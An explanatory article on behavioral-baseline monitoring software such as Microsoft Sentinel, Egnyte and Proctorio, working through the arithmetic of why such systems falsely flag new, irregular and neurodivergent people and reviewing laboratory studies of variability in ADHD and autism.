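# Behavioral-Baseline Monitoring and False Flags on Atypical People

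## How monitoring software decides that a person is behaving unusually

Behavioral-baseline monitoring is a way to look for misconduct without knowing in advance what form it will take. Software records what people normally do on a computer system and compares their later behavior with that record, called the baseline. If the behavior departs far enough from the baseline, the software flags it for review. A flag is not a finding of guilt. Banks use such methods to detect fraud, universities use them in online exams, and companies use them against insider threat, meaning harm to an organization by someone with authorized access. Some tools that monitor how people use AI systems now take the same approach.

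The weakness of this approach is that unusual behavior is not necessarily bad behavior. People may depart from the baseline while doing nothing wrong because they are new to a job, keep irregular hours, have just returned from long leave or are neurodivergent (their minds work differently from most, as in autism, ADHD, dyslexia or Tourette syndrome). Whether they attract more false flags than their colleagues depends first on what the system compares them with, which varies considerably between products.

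Security vendors call their version of behavioral-baseline monitoring user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA). The "entities" are devices, applications and other things that leave traces in a log. In its documentation for Sentinel, a UEBA product, Microsoft describes activity outside the normal range as "anomalous and therefore suspicious". On the same page, Microsoft says of the product's customizable models that an anomaly is not necessarily a sign of malicious or even suspicious behavior. Both statements describe how people use these systems.

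### From a log entry to a flag

Suppose an employee downloads a batch of files at 2 a.m. The storage service adds an entry to a log of millions, recording the account name, action, time, network address and usually the device.

The software then compares the entry with a baseline. The file-storage company Egnyte describes its method in unusual detail. Its *Unusual Access* model divides the day into six four-hour blocks and keeps separate download statistics for each user in each block. It flags downloads that spike within a block or occur in a block when that user is normally inactive. In Egnyte's example, a person usually works between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., so downloads between 4 and 8 a.m. trigger a flag. The 2 a.m. download would also trigger one, unless the employee works at night often enough for the baseline to include it. This is an own-history comparison, meaning that the software judges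 a person's behavior only against that person's own past.

Small design choices affect what the software counts as unusual. Egnyte's blocks run on Coordinated Universal Time, so a Londoner who starts work at 8 every morning falls into the 8-to-noon block in winter and the 4-to-8 block in summer.

Next the software converts the distance from the baseline into an anomaly score. Sentinel scores each activity from 0 (benign) to 10 (highly anomalous). According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, the score reflects how likely this user is to perform this activity, given the past behavior of the user and the user's peers. A high score therefore means that the activity is unexpected for that user, and a score of 9 does not mean a 90% chance of wrongdoing.

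The threshold is the score above which the software flags a person, and the customer often sets it. Egnyte's rule for total daily downloads multiplies each user's predicted number by 1.5, 4.5 or 15, depending on the setting, so the limit for someone predicted to download ten files a day is 15, 45 or 150. Its time-of-day rule instead uses the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the user's own past days. For a person whose morning downloads range from 5 to 80 files, Egnyte puts these limits at about 64, 71 and 78. According to Texas A&M University's *Insider Risk Management* page, written for the university's own staff, a sudden download of ten times a user's normal volume triggers an investigation.

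A person should then review the flag. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* covers an alert named "Unusual file download (by user)" in Defender for Cloud Apps, a product that monitors cloud services. Analysts following the guide sort alerts into true positives (confirmed malicious activity), benign true positives (suspicious but authorized activity, such as a security test) and false positives. If someone other than the legitimate user made the download, the guide recommends suspending the user, marking the account as compromised and resetting the password. If the user just had more to download than usual, the analyst dismisses the alert.

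Analysts find out whether an alert is a false positive mostly by asking. Elastic, another security vendor, has a rule for sign-ins at odd hours, *Unusual Hour for a User to Logon*, whose review steps include contacting the account owner. Elastic lists people working late or traveling as known causes of false positives. For an alert about location, Microsoft's *Tutorial* on investigating incidents also suggests checking whether the user's peers connect from the same places, which would strengthen the case for a false positive. This check is sensible, but it doesn't help someone with an innocent habit that no colleague shares.

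Talhah Mir, a program manager at Microsoft, said reviewers should start by assuming that the user is probably just trying to do their job. This is a vendor's account of good practice, not evidence of how reviewers behave. Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* explains how customers can attach automatic remedial actions to alerts, so the software can act before anyone reviews the alert. For Sentinel, Microsoft advises customers to use scores to rank what to look at, not as the sole trigger for an alert.

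### Own history, peers and the whole organization

Sentinel makes three comparisons. It sets an activity against the user's own history, against the behavior of the user's peers, and against the behavior of the whole organization. Each check has its own lookback period, the number of past days from which the software builds the baseline. Microsoft publishes them:

| What Sentinel checks | First time for this user | Uncommon for this user | Uncommon among peers | Uncommon in the organization |
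|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, app or resource | 180 days | 10 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| Country of connection | 90 days | 10 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Device used to connect | 30 days | 10 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| Browser or internet provider | 30 days | 10 days | 30 days | 30 days |

These settings are the same in the 2024 version of Microsoft's reference page and the edition it kept for its China cloud in March 2026. According to both, Sentinel labels an account "new" if it is under 30 days old and "dormant" if nobody has used it for 180 days.

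In Sentinel, "first time" and "uncommon" mean first or uncommon within the lookback period. If an employee last opened a folder seven months ago, Sentinel treats the next opening as the first. An employee who runs a report on the first of every month has no earlier run within the 10-day window. When someone returns from seven months of parental leave, their account is dormant and every action on it counts as a first. None of the listed checks covers the hour of the day, so the 2 a.m. download would stand out only for its volume, device or location, if at all.

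To compare a user with peers, Microsoft ranks the user's peers by shared security groups, mailing lists and other factors, gives small groups more weight than large ones, and stores the top 20. These peers have similar access to the organization's systems but may have different working habits, so a night worker whose 20 nearest peers all work by day will look unusual beside them.

Because the software also compares a person with the whole organization, the same innocent act can raise a flag at one employer and not at another. Shechter and Patil (2025), in *Microsoft Sentinel's AI-driven UEBA ushers in the next era of behavioral analytics*, give the example of a user who signs in from an uncommon location for the first time. Sentinel treats this as an anomaly in a tightly controlled company, but not in one that relies on vendors around the world.

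Other vendors combine the comparisons differently. Proofpoint's *Anomaly Detection* uses two medians, one for the user's own activity and one for all users in the organization. The comparisons can give different results for atypical people. Someone who has downloaded files at 2 a.m. for years looks normal against their own history but unusual against everyone else's. Outsiders cannot tell from Sentinel's published settings which comparison takes priority because, as Microsoft notes, its anomaly models do not map one-to-one onto the individual checks.

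Exam software can identify unusual behavior without using a student's history. Proctorio is a browser extension that records students during online exams and gives each attempt a suspicion level. According to Temple University's *Best Practices* guide for its teachers, Proctorio's "abnormalities" are statistically significant differences between one test taker's actions and the rest of the exams in the class. They affect the suspicion level but not the grade. Proctorio (2020) likewise wrote in a public FAQ that the software flags behavior for its "stark irregularity" compared with other exam attempts, and that the instructor makes the final decision.

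This method compares each student with the rest of the class. A student with motor tics may behave the same way in twenty exams and still look as irregular in the twentieth as in the first. Proctorio responded to concerns about students who move a lot by saying that the system is not very sensitive in most cases, that subtle movements are unlikely to lead to a flag, and that the instructor can review the recording anyway. Its assurance about subtle movements does not cover more pronounced ones, which are the harder case. The suspicion level also depends on a set of measurements of each camera image. Instructors choose how heavily each measurement counts and can change the weights after the exam, and the software then recalculates the level.

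### Baselines, fixed rules and models trained on past cases

Plenty of software flags people without using a baseline. The simplest alternative is a fixed rule. *Microsoft 365 Mass download by a single user* (Songer, 2021), a rule written for Elastic's product, flags any user with more than 50 downloads in one minute. The limit is the same for a new employee as for one with twenty years of records. The rule lists its known false positives as "Unknown". Products often combine fixed rules with baselines. Palo Alto Networks' *Policies for Detecting Threats*, for example, distinguishes "dynamic" policies, which derive a baseline from past actions by the user and others in the organization, from "static" policies, which use predefined thresholds.

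Other models learn to separate malicious from harmless activity using past records that people have labeled. *MambaITD* (2025) does this with the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created by simulating a company. One version of the dataset holds about 32.8 million events from 1,000 users over 17 months, and 7,323 of those events are labeled anomalous. The MambaITD researchers trained their model on 80% of the data and added artificial copies of the malicious pattern because it was rare. The model's score measures how closely activity resembles known wrongdoing. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) uses data from the same simulated company but removes every malicious record before training. Its model is a baseline system because it learns only what normal activity looks like.

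Fixed rules, trained models and baseline systems flag innocent people for different reasons, so evidence about errors in one kind of system may not apply to another. A fixed rule flags innocent people who happen to meet its criteria. A trained model flags those who resemble past offenders, or who resemble people whom past investigators took for offenders. Only a baseline system flags people for departing from a record of normal behavior. If a study finds that a welfare agency's trained model flags disabled claimants too often, that is a reason to look for the same problem in Sentinel, but it doesn't show that Sentinel has it.

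### Who counts as atypical

An atypical person here is anyone whose innocent behavior is unusual for a given system. The term covers very different people, and the software has trouble with them for different reasons.

Vendors handle new people, who have little history, in opposite ways, so one product could flag a recruit in the same week that another would not. Skyhigh Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Anomalies* explains that new users need 30 days of activity for a baseline, and that the product generates no anomalies in that period. Egnyte waits for 60 days of user history, expressly to prevent a high number of false positives. Microsoft's unusual-download alert has a learning period of only seven days, while its alert for unusual access to financial or network files generally takes 21 to 45 days. Elastic's *Rare User Logon* (2021) rule instead looks for unfamiliar account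 names, because attackers create new accounts and take over abandoned ones. Elastic acknowledges that a newly created account may briefly trigger the rule.

A change of role can also make an established employee's behavior look new. Microsoft lists new administrators and employees who have changed roles among the common false positives in Sentinel, because their first administrative actions register as first-time or uncommon.

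Even years of history may predict little about a person with irregular habits. Elastic mentions engineers who log in to a production server only when something breaks. Frequent travelers are another example, and Microsoft recommends putting them in a group that is excluded from the location alert. This works because an employer knows who travels for business and can easily record it. Exempting a person whose hours are irregular because of ADHD would require that person to disclose a diagnosis or a manager to guess at one.

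A neurodivergent person may have a long, steady history of behavior that is unlike anyone else's. In principle, comparing the person with their own history should work well, because the unusual pattern is the baseline, while comparing them with peers should work poorly. If the pattern is also uneven, with long bursts of work followed by quiet days, for example, comparison with their own history may work poorly too. These are inferences from how the software works. Measurement is needed to show how much neurodivergent people differ, on average, in the behavior the software records.

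### Why most flags fall on innocent people

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an organization has 4,000 staff, 5 of whom are malicious. The base rate, the share of all monitored people who did what the system is looking for, is 5 in 4,000, or 0.125%. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of malicious people and that its false-positive rate, the share of innocent people it flags, is 2%.

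- Malicious people flagged: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
- Innocent people flagged: 0.02 × 3,995 = 79.9
- Total flagged: about 84

Precision is the share of flagged people who did what the system is looking for. Here it is 4.5 / 84.4, or about 5%. Nineteen out of twenty flags fall on innocent people, although the detector is "90% accurate" in the sense that a sales brochure might use. In general:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

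Improving the detection rate hardly helps. A detector that caught all five malicious employees would still have a precision of just under 6%. Raising precision to one half would require the false-positive rate to fall from 2% to about 0.11%, or one innocent employee in roughly 890. Axelsson made this argument about attacks on computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), concluding that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance.

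The arithmetic is also a reason to be careful with results from simulated data. The CERT version described above has 70 malicious users among its 1,000, a base rate of 7%. The same imaginary detector would flag 63 of them and about 19 innocent people, for a precision of 77%. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) criticizes the related habit, common in research papers, of reporting ROC curves, which plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate. Neither rate depends on the base rate, so the curve can look excellent without showing the practical burden of false positives. For that reason, the paper uses precision as part of its main measure. It also repeats an older warning that synthetic insider data should not stand in for a real deployment.

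In the example, the flag rate, meaning the share of all staff flagged whether guilty or not, is 84 in 4,000, or 2.1%, almost the same as the false-positive rate of 2%. When wrongdoing is this rare, a group's flag rate is a reasonable estimate of its false-positive rate. This is useful because organizations usually know whom they flagged but seldom know for certain who was guilty. The estimate is unreliable where wrongdoing is common, or much more common in one group than in another.

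The 2% figure is an average, so the 80 innocent people flagged could be a random draw from the staff or largely the same people every time. If the detector runs once a month and its errors are random, about 21% of innocent staff will be flagged at least once in a year, and few will be flagged more than twice. If the errors instead follow from stable features of how people work, far fewer people will be flagged, but they will be flagged repeatedly.

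### How common workplace monitoring is

Thousands of employers track their workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications, according to *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News in August 2026. Many adopted the tools during the coronavirus pandemic and kept them. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, said many employers are open about what they use and involve employee boards, while others score and rank staff without their knowledge. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, advised people to expect some monitoring on any machine their employer issues.

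Most of the cases in the report involve counting and timing, which need no baseline. A clinic timed the phone calls and appointments of a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, and asked in performance reviews why she took so long with each patient. She saw people with chronic illnesses and often worked through interpreters.

Baseline monitoring attracts less notice, partly because nobody has to turn it on. Microsoft's anomaly detection policies in Defender for Cloud Apps are on by default. Since June 2025, the company has been moving them to a model that adjusts its detection logic without any action by the customer.

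## What the arithmetic predicts for new and irregular people

Security vendors argue that baselines are fairer than common norms. In TechRadar's *How bias can undermine insider threat monitoring*, Chris Denbigh-White, chief security officer at the vendor Next DLP, objects to software that treats odd hours or connections from several countries as suspicious in themselves, because such rules don't account for flexible contracts and business travel. He prefers systems that use a baseline. Securonix's *Breaking Bias* adds that a baseline "unique to each user" avoids singling people out for their job role, nationality or unconventional hours. Neither article offers flag rates as evidence, but the argument can be stated exactly in mathematics, and it is correct under its own assumptions.

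### Why a personal baseline treats everyone alike

Take one behavior, such as the number of files a person downloads in a day. Let m be the mean of that person's past days and s their standard deviation, the usual measure of how much the days vary. The anomaly score for today's value x is

z = (x − m) / s

and the software flags the person when z is above 3. Actual products use percentiles, medians and scores of their own, so the rates below show how this type of rule behaves and do not predict the rate of any one product.

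Suppose a person's innocent days follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the history is long enough for m and s to match the true mean and standard deviation. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns every bell curve into the same standard one, where a share of 0.00135 lies beyond 3 in each tail (Statistics By Jim). The false-positive rate per day is therefore 0.135%, or one day in about 740, for everyone. Someone who downloads 10 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 2, has a limit of 16. Someone who averages 400, with a standard deviation of 150, has a limit of 850 and is falsely flagged at the same rate.

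Laboratory medicine offers an empirical test of the idea, since a laboratory can compare a blood result with the range for healthy people in general or with the patient's own earlier results. *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals* (Røys, Viste and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on repeated samples from 30 healthy adults. The general range kept flagging the same people, whose natural level was high or low. Personal limits spread the flags more evenly and, for phosphate, also reduced the share of results flagged from 5.4% to 3.7%.

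The equality applies only to false flags. An extra 50 files would stand out for the first downloader above but fall within the second's ordinary variation, which is a problem for the employer, though not for an innocent employee.

### Short histories

A new employee's m and s are estimates from a few days, and both may be off. If the history has n days, the difference between today's value and m has a variance of σ²(1 + 1/n), where σ is the true standard deviation: today's value varies, and so does the mean of the past days. Dividing by the estimate s instead of σ then replaces the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails. Its shape depends on a number called the degrees of freedom, here n − 1. So

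P(z > 3) = P(t > 3 / √(1 + 1/n)), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

With ten days of history, the right-hand limit is 3 / √1.1 = 2.86, and a t variable with 9 degrees of freedom exceeds that 0.94% of the time, seven times the rate for an established colleague. Coskun (2024), in *Prediction interval*, uses the same two adjustments to predict a patient's next test result from a few earlier ones.

| Days of history | Innocent days flagged at z > 3 | Threshold that restores 0.135% |
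|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5% | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.94% | 4.3 |
| 30 | 0.31% | 3.3 |
| 60 | 0.21% | 3.2 |
| Very long | 0.135% | 3.0 |

The 0.94% is an average over recruits whose false-positive rates differ widely. One recruit in ten will, by luck, have such a uniform first ten days that s is 0.68σ or less. Even if the mean is right, the software will then flag that person on 2% or more of innocent days. Another one in ten will have such a varied start that the rate falls below one day in 15,000. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes the same pattern in factory monitoring, where some limits set from a finite record are too strict and others too loose. In offices, the false-positive rate is probably higher than the formula predicts, because a recruit's first two weeks are often induction training, which is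 more uniform than the job that follows.

The recruit's disadvantage shrinks over time if the baseline grows by a day each day. *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables* (Quesenberry, 1993) relies on an earlier proof that scores from such a growing baseline are independent once adjusted for the length of the history, so the daily rates can be combined exactly. Between day 11 and day 60, a recruit has about a 16% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 6.5% for an established colleague over the same 50 days.

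A baseline with a fixed ten-day lookback period never grows, so an employee of twenty years has the same 0.94% rate as a new recruit. If those ten days are calendar days, they include only six to eight working days, and the rate is higher.

The effect can reverse if the software includes today's value in the baseline before scoring it. In that case, z cannot exceed (n − 1)/√n, a ceiling that also appears in the formula NIST, the US standards institute, gives for a common outlier test. For ten values the ceiling is 2.85, so a recruit could copy the entire file server in the second week without being flagged.

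### Correcting for a short history, and what it costs

Raising the threshold while the history is short corrects for this. With ten days of history, the threshold becomes 4.29, which is the t value for 9 degrees of freedom (4.09 in the table published by IUPAC, the international chemistry union) multiplied by √1.1. Quesenberry simulated an equivalent correction 5,000 times for each of several baseline lengths. In theory, the chance of at least one false signal in 30 points is 1 − 0.99865³⁰, or 3.97%. The simulated rates were between 3.9% and 4.5% for every baseline from 5 to 100 points.

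A higher threshold also misses more real departures. If someone with ten days of history departs from normal by four true standard deviations on a single day, a threshold of 3 catches it about 80% of the time and a threshold of 4.3 less than half the time. Lasting changes can be even harder to detect. In Quesenberry's simulations, a permanent jump of three standard deviations after ten points triggered the corrected rule within 30 points only 25% of the time, compared with 100% when the true mean and standard deviation were known. The detection rate drops partly because the new, higher values enter the baseline and inflate s.

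A cumulative-sum rule, which adds up smaller departures over successive points, recovers most of that loss. It caught 98% of the same jumps with about the same rate of false signals. An employer who worries about slow leaks can therefore protect recruits with little loss of detection, but adding up days doesn't help detect a theft that takes one night.

The amount of history needed depends on the rule and on the kind of guarantee an organization wants. Jiang and Yang cite quality-control literature that recommends at least 300 observations for uncorrected limits on single values, and about 40 with a correction. At one observation per working day, collecting 300 takes more than a year. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) studies a chart that monitors variability and widens its limits so that the chance of a false alarm within 1,000 samples is 25%. Even with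 the wider limits, shorter baselines cause more of the false alarms to come early, so a correction can give recruits the intended overall chance of a false flag while still concentrating the flags in their first weeks.

Røys and colleagues use another remedy, which is to blend the person's own mean with the group's:

expected level = group mean + B × (own mean − group mean)

B = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within a person / n)

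If people differ from each other as much as one person's days differ, B is 0.5 after one day and 0.91 after ten. With a limit set for a 0.135% false-positive rate overall, someone whose true level is two standard deviations above the group mean has a rate of about 1.2% on the first day, when only the group mean is available, and 0.23% after ten days. Using ten days of personal history alone, the rate would be 0.94%. Anti-doping laboratories use a related scheme. They compare an athlete's first blood sample with population limits and later samples with limits that adapt to the athlete's own results, according to *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*.

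### Other people's norms

Blending is stable because it assumes that everyone's days vary by the same amount, as does any system that uses each person's own mean but one shared standard deviation. For someone 1.5 times as variable as the norm, a threshold of three shared standard deviations is only two of their own, which a bell curve exceeds 2.3% of the time. That false-positive rate is 17 times the intended one, and a longer history does not reduce it. For someone twice as variable as the norm, the rate is 6.7%. Someone half as variable gets a false flag about once in a billion days.

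Røys and colleagues had this problem with the hormone cortisol. Their method's limits were designed to flag 5% of healthy results, but it flagged 16.4% when they took its settings from a study of biological variation. They suspect unequal variability, because that study had excluded seven of its 14 men before the rest looked uniform enough to share one estimate of variability. The same arithmetic would apply to anyone who varies 1.5 times as much as their colleagues, though whether people with ADHD do would have to be measured.

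In a peer comparison, both m and s come from other people. If someone's usual level is two peer standard deviations above the peer mean, and their days vary as much as the peers' values do, a rise of one more standard deviation triggers a flag. The software therefore flags this person on 15.9% of innocent days, or about one in six. If their usual level is three standard deviations high, it flags half of all days. It flags steadier people less often, so a person two standard deviations high with half the peers' spread is flagged on 2.3% of days.

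The effect reverses for someone whose usual level is two standard deviations below the peers. That person would need a departure of five standard deviations to be flagged, which happens by chance about once in 3.5 million days. The software would rarely detect that person's misconduct, because even large changes still look ordinary beside the peers.

### Irregular habits

Even with a long personal history and a personal standard deviation, the bell curve is still an assumption. Many people's work does not follow one. It has long runs of ordinary days and occasional extreme ones, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed.

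The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is a convenient model of the person's actual habits, as distinct from uncertainty about them. Its variance is 3, so its standard deviation is √3, and a threshold of three standard deviations is 3√3, or about 5.2. The software flags a day when t exceeds that value, which happens 0.69% of the time. This is five times the rate for a colleague whose habits follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. Collecting more data would measure the person's habits more precisely but would not lower the rate. Bringing it down to the bell curve's 0.135% would require a t value of 9.22, according to NIST, or a threshold of 5.3 standard deviations.

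People who switch between two kinds of day fare differently depending on how often they switch. Suppose a person downloads a files on most days and a larger number, b, on a share p of days. The mean is a + p(b − a) and the standard deviation is (b − a)√(p(1 − p)), so on a busy day

z = √((1 − p) / p)

The size of the jump cancels out, so the score exceeds 3 whenever p is below one in ten, whether the busy day involves 50 files or 50,000. An employee who compiles a report on one working day in 21 scores √20, or 4.5, every month, however much history the system has. An employee who works in bursts every fourth day scores only 1.7 and is never flagged. Random variation among the ordinary days lowers these scores slightly, but an own-history comparison still flags rare bursts and not frequent ones. A system that accounts for the calendar could predict the monthly report, but not when an on-call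 engineer will be needed.

### From one day to a year

Small daily false-positive rates add up. If flags on different days are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 250 working days is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵⁰, where p is now the daily rate.

| Innocent person and comparison | Daily rate | Expected flags in 250 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped habits, long own history | 0.135% | 0.3 | 29% |
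| Heavy-tailed habits, long own history | 0.69% | 1.7 | 82% |
| Bell-shaped habits, ten-day lookback all year | 0.94% | 2.3 | 91% |
| 1.5 times as variable, shared standard deviation | 2.3% | 5.7 | Over 99% |
| Usual level two peer standard deviations high, peer comparison | 15.9% | 40 | Practically certain |

Independence is a strong assumption. A deadline, an illness or a house move can produce several odd days in a row, and with a ten-day lookback, each day's baseline overlaps with the next day's. If flags cluster, the expected number stays the same but they fall into fewer episodes, so the chance of at least one flag is lower than the table shows.

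The table covers only one behavior. If software scored ten independent behaviors this way, the best-placed employee's daily false-flag rate would rise from 0.135% to 1.3%, and the chance of at least one false flag in a year would rise from 29% to 97%. Detectors that combine many features into one score can also treat groups unequally for reasons this arithmetic does not capture.

Doping control has the same problem of repeated testing. A clean athlete's values can fall outside his individual limits up to 1% of the time, so over 43 independent samples he has up to a 35% chance of at least one such value. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* argues one side of a contested case with 43 valid samples. Two of the athlete's hemoglobin values lay outside his individual limits, one of them after a legal blood donation. None came near the limits for the general population.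 The case doesn't settle whether he doped, but it shows that a personal baseline can flag someone whom the population limits would not.

### New tools, long leave and changed routines

When a rule flags the first use of an application, folder or device, the number of flags depends on how often a person does something absent from the lookback period, not on a standard deviation. Nearly everything a recruit does is absent from that period. Established staff are flagged less often the more regularly they return to the same tools.

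Suppose an employee uses each of 40 tools about once every 180 days, at random. With a 180-day lookback, the chance that any given use counts as a first is (1 − 1/180)¹⁸⁰, or 37%, which gives about 15 false "firsts" every 180 days. A colleague who knows the tools equally well but uses them all every week has practically none.

Long leave causes false flags when software records absence as zero activity. Once zeros fill the lookback period, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, and any work is infinitely unusual. As the employee works again, the baseline becomes a mixture of zeros and normal days, and the formula for two kinds of day applies. The score stays above 3 until working days make up a tenth of the lookback period. An employee who resumes normal work is therefore flagged for the first three days with a 30-day lookback, and for the first 18 with a 180-day lookback. Leaving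 absent days out of the baseline avoids this if the employee returns to the old routine. Someone who returns part-time or to another job will still depart from the old record.

After a lasting change of routine, the number of false flags depends mainly on how fast the baseline adapts. Many systems could use a moving average, which shifts a fixed fraction of the way toward each new day's value. Suppose a promotion raises someone's usual level by three standard deviations, while the standard deviation used for scoring stays fixed. The chance of a flag on the first day is 50%. If the average moves 5% of the way each day, the chance is still 16% on the ninth day, and the employee can expect three or four false flags in the first 21 working days. If it moves 20% each day, the expected number is about one.

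Elastic's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?* describes UBA software as continually adapting to changes in user patterns. Fast adaptation suits people whose routines change for innocent reasons, but it also lets a patient thief steal a little more each week until the baseline includes the theft.

### When analysts review a fixed number of people

Some organizations have no threshold in practice, because their analysts review only as many top-ranked cases as they have time for. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) cites research that evaluates detectors by such investigation budgets, and another system that placed nearly all simulated attacks in its top 20 entries. A quota keeps the workload predictable, but with a quota of 20, analysts will review 20 people even on a day when all the staff are innocent. A quota also makes each person's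 chance of review depend on everyone else's scores.

Suppose that in the organization with 4,000 staff, 200 employees (5%) are 1.5 times as variable as the rest, the software uses a shared standard deviation, and analysts review the 20 highest scores each day. The cutoff for review is then about 2.7 shared standard deviations, and the 200 variable employees account for about seven of the 20 daily reviews, ten times their colleagues' rate per person. If the software instead used each employee's own standard deviation, and everyone's behavior followed a bell curve, they would account for one.

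Scoring each person against their own standard deviation does not fully solve the problem. If the 200 instead have heavy-tailed habits, they still fill about two of the 20 daily review places. An employer that cut the quota to four a day to spare innocent staff would reduce the total number of reviews, but people with regular habits would benefit most. The 200's share of reviews would rise from 10% to about 30%, because heavy tails matter most at the very top of a ranking.

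### Whom an own-history comparison protects

The vendors' argument holds best for people who are unusual in a steady way, such as permanent night workers. It also holds for people whose activity varies widely from day to day, if the software measures each person's own variability and their high-activity days are reasonably frequent.

Comparing people with their own history helps much less with recruits, people back from leave and people who have changed jobs. Their excess flags fade as the baseline catches up, and a higher threshold can reduce them until then. The excess flags don't fade for people with rare, irregular bursts of innocent activity, because the rule flags them even though their baseline is already accurate.

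These categories overlap. An autistic recruit with a steady but unusual routine will eventually be among the employees least likely to be falsely flagged. But until there is enough personal history, software that falls back on peer data compares that recruit with people whose routines are very different.

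## Laboratory measurements of neurodivergent people

The arithmetic for irregular people used an imagined employee whose days vary 1.5 times as much as a colleague's. Psychologists have measured how much neurodivergent people vary, mostly over seconds and mostly in people with ADHD, by comparing people who have a diagnosis with people who don't. None of the experiments described here ran a monitoring system or recorded logins, downloads or file access, so they don't measure how often software flags neurodivergent people.

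### Reaction times

In a typical test, a person presses a key each time a symbol appears on a screen, dozens or hundreds of times. The standard deviation of those reaction times measures how much the person varies, as s does for daily downloads. *Reaction time variability in ADHD* (Kofler, Rapport and colleagues, 2013) combined 283 studies comparing 9,780 people with ADHD and 12,024 typically developing people. Those with ADHD varied more on average, by 0.76 standard deviations for children and adolescents and 0.46 for adults. These standard deviations measure how much people differ from one another in variability. The two groups' scores overlapped by 55% among children and adolescents and 70% among adults. If adults' scores follow a bell curve, about a third of adults with ADHD are steadier than the average adult without it.

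The size of the gap depends on the test. *Attention deficit in primary school age children* (2023), a meta-analysis of seven studies that used the same attention test, estimates it at 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.66.

These gaps are distances between groups, so they can't be used directly in the arithmetic, which uses the ratio of one person's spread to another's. A few studies report enough to calculate that ratio. Schachar, Dupuis and colleagues (2022), in *Autism Spectrum Disorder and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, tested people aged 6 to 17 in clinics and among visitors to a science museum. The museum sample included 926 with an ADHD diagnosis and 14,842 controls. *Electroencephalography complexity in resting and task states in adults with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* gives average standard deviations of 101.5 milliseconds for adults with ADHD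 and 85.3 for their peers. *Remote Administration of ADHD-Sensitive Cognitive Tasks* reports medians for about 20 people in each group, who repeated the same test over ten weeks.

| Group | Within-person spread, as a multiple of the comparison group's |
|---|---|
| Young people with ADHD, museum sample | 1.07 |
| Autistic young people | 1.11 |
| Adults with ADHD, laboratory test | 1.19 |
| People with ADHD, remote test, first session | 1.36 |
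| Imagined employee in the arithmetic | 1.50 |
| People with ADHD, remote test, week 2 | 1.74 |

Most of the ratios are well below 1.5. With a threshold of three shared standard deviations, a ratio of 1.19 gives a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, compared with 2.3% for a ratio of 1.5. Schachar's clinic patients with ADHD showed about twice the difference that the museum visitors did, which would still put their ratio below 1.2. The one ratio above 1.5 comes from 37 people and was unstable, since the groups did not differ significantly in week 6 but did again in week 10.

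A modest difference between group averages can produce a large difference in how many people from each group are at the extreme, where software looks for anomalies. Most people with ADHD would still be far from that extreme. In the adult laboratory study, the standard deviation between people was about 16 milliseconds in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, 5% of the adults with ADHD were at least 1.5 times as variable as the average peer, compared with 0.4% of the peers.

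The shape of the variability also matters. Some researchers split reaction times into a bell-shaped part and a tail of unusually slow responses. In the studies that Kofler and colleagues collected, the gap between people with and without ADHD was 0.99 for the tail and 0.39 for the spread of the bell-shaped part, although only seven or eight studies measured each. If people's working habits were heavy-tailed in the same way, comparing each person with their own history would protect people with ADHD less well than vendors suggest. That is a large assumption, because a half-second lapse of attention and an unusual day's work may have nothing in common.

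Variability is fairly stable within a person. The average correlation between two tests, usually a week apart, was 0.76, so a baseline could in principle account for how variable someone is. But stimulant medication reduced variability by 0.74 standard deviations, enough that a person's baseline might no longer fit them after they start or stop treatment.

High variability is also not unique to ADHD, since adults with ADHD were no more variable than adults with other clinical diagnoses. The evidence on autism conflicts. Schachar and colleagues found slightly more variability in autistic young people than in controls, but *Ex-Gaussian, Frequency and Reward Analyses Reveal Specificity of Reaction Time Fluctuations* (Adamo, Hodsoll and colleagues, 2018) linked reaction time fluctuations to ADHD traits and not to autistic ones. An estimated 40% to 70% of autistic people also have ADHD, so some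 of the variability in autistic samples may come from ADHD.

*Increased intra-individual variability among individuals with ADHD* (Barneron, Saka and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to real records and longer timescales by analyzing results from the entrance test for Israeli universities, which lasts about three hours and covers each subject in two equivalent chapters. It measures each examinee's inconsistency as the difference between the two chapter scores. The 3,243 examinees with ADHD were less consistent than more than 200,000 controls, but only by 0.06 to 0.17 standard deviations, depending on the subject and on whether they had received accommodations such as extra breaks. If the score differences follow a bell curve centered on zero, the typical gap between chapters was roughly 1.05 to 1.13 times as large for examinees with ADHD as for controls.

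Barneron and colleagues suggest that many examinees with ADHD had probably taken medication, which may hide some of the difference. Chance variation in scores may hide some too, because each chapter has only about 20 questions. An exam also gives everyone the same task at the same time, while a job leaves people freer to choose when and how they work, so their work logs could differ more than their exam scores do.

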